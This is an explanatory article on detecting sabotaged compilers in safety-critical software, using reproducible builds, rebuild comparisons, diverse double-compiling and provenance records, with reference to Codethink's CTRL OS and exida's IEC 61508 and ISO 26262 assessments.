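Codethink's reference version runs on a single managed service. If both builds use the same altered compiler, both will contain 95 and the results will match. But Albertella also proposes setting up the service again on different hardware, with a different operating system and supporting tools, and comparing its output for a reference program. This comes closer to using the separate machine that would expose an altered copy.

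Large projects save time by reusing stored intermediate files from earlier builds, and an intruder could replace one of them with a version containing the wrong limit. Albertella recommends periodically rebuilding everything from source, perhaps every weekend, and comparing the result with a build that used the stored files. This would catch the altered file, whether an intruder or a damaged disk had changed it.

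Albertella also suggests using the new version of a tool to rebuild a program that the team has already checked. If a sabotaged official update makes the compiler write 95 where the old version wrote 80, comparing the two builds reveals the difference, even though every customer has received the same update. The comparison would also reveal the version of the attack that uses two comparisons, which could pass the old tests. This method works best for small updates, because a major new version may legitimately change thousands of instructions, and the attacker's change could go unnoticed among them.

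Albertella argues that the team may be able to skip retesting the finished program if a change to the inputs leaves it identical. This reasoning holds even if someone has sabotaged the tools, since identical programs behave identically on the same hardware. However, if a sabotaged program passed its original tests, nothing would prompt the team to test it again.

In May 2025, Codethink (2025) published exida's assessment of the safety argument for CTRL OS, Codethink's reproducible version of Linux, for uses up to SIL 3 and ASIL D. Codethink described its work as engineering "safety, security, and reliability", but exida assessed whether the safety argument satisfied IEC 61508 and ISO 26262.

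The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework, which exida has also assessed, is a method for organising evidence about software. Codethink lists its six principles as provenance, construction, changes, expectations, results and confidence, each linked to objectives in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. Provenance, meaning where software comes from, is the most relevant to a compromised tool. A team that records where its compiler came from can check whether its copy is genuine. The tool clauses of the two standards do not require this check. According to Codethink, exida's assessment covered functional safety under IEC 61508, so exida's approval does not show that the framework would stop an attacker.

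### Obstacles in safety work

Safety projects already control their tools and settings closely, which makes reproducible builds easier. But every builder has to use the one qualified version of the compiler to get identical output, so a compromised official release would affect them all.

An old qualified compiler may also write the date into its output, with no option to turn this off. The vendor could add the option, but the new version would need more qualification work. The team could use a separate program to remove the date from the finished file, but that program would modify safety-related code and might need qualification too. A simpler solution is to remove the date only from the copies used for the comparison. The team then has to check separately that the date field in the delivered file contains only a date.

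Licences are a more practical problem. Vendors often tie a commercial compiler to a named user or a particular machine, so an outside assessor may have to buy another licence. The assessor also needs the product's source code, which manufacturers are usually reluctant to share. Another department of the manufacturer could do the second build instead. This would still reveal an altered copy of the compiler on one server, provided the two departments don't share administrators or get their tools from the same source.

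Customers usually cannot rebuild a commercial compiler, because its source is secret. They would have to rely on the vendor, or on an assessor with access to the source, to rebuild it and carry out diverse double-compiling. Ferrocene is an exception among qualified compilers because its source is public, but rebuilding it to get an identical file may still take considerable work.

Many projects also have no second qualified compiler for their processor, but a team can use an unqualified compiler purely as a check. The unqualified compiler's output never reaches the product, so it needs no qualification as long as the team does not use the results to justify dropping other work.

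But two different compilers normally produce different machine code from the same source, even when both are correct, so the team cannot compare the files bit for bit. It has to compare how the programs behave, for example by giving both versions of `limit_pressure` every whole-number pressure from 1 to 200 bar. If only one compiler is compromised, the two versions will disagree at 90 bar. Testing every input is feasible for a function with one input and 200 possible values, but a function with four such inputs has 1.6 billion combinations, and one that depends on earlier readings has far more.
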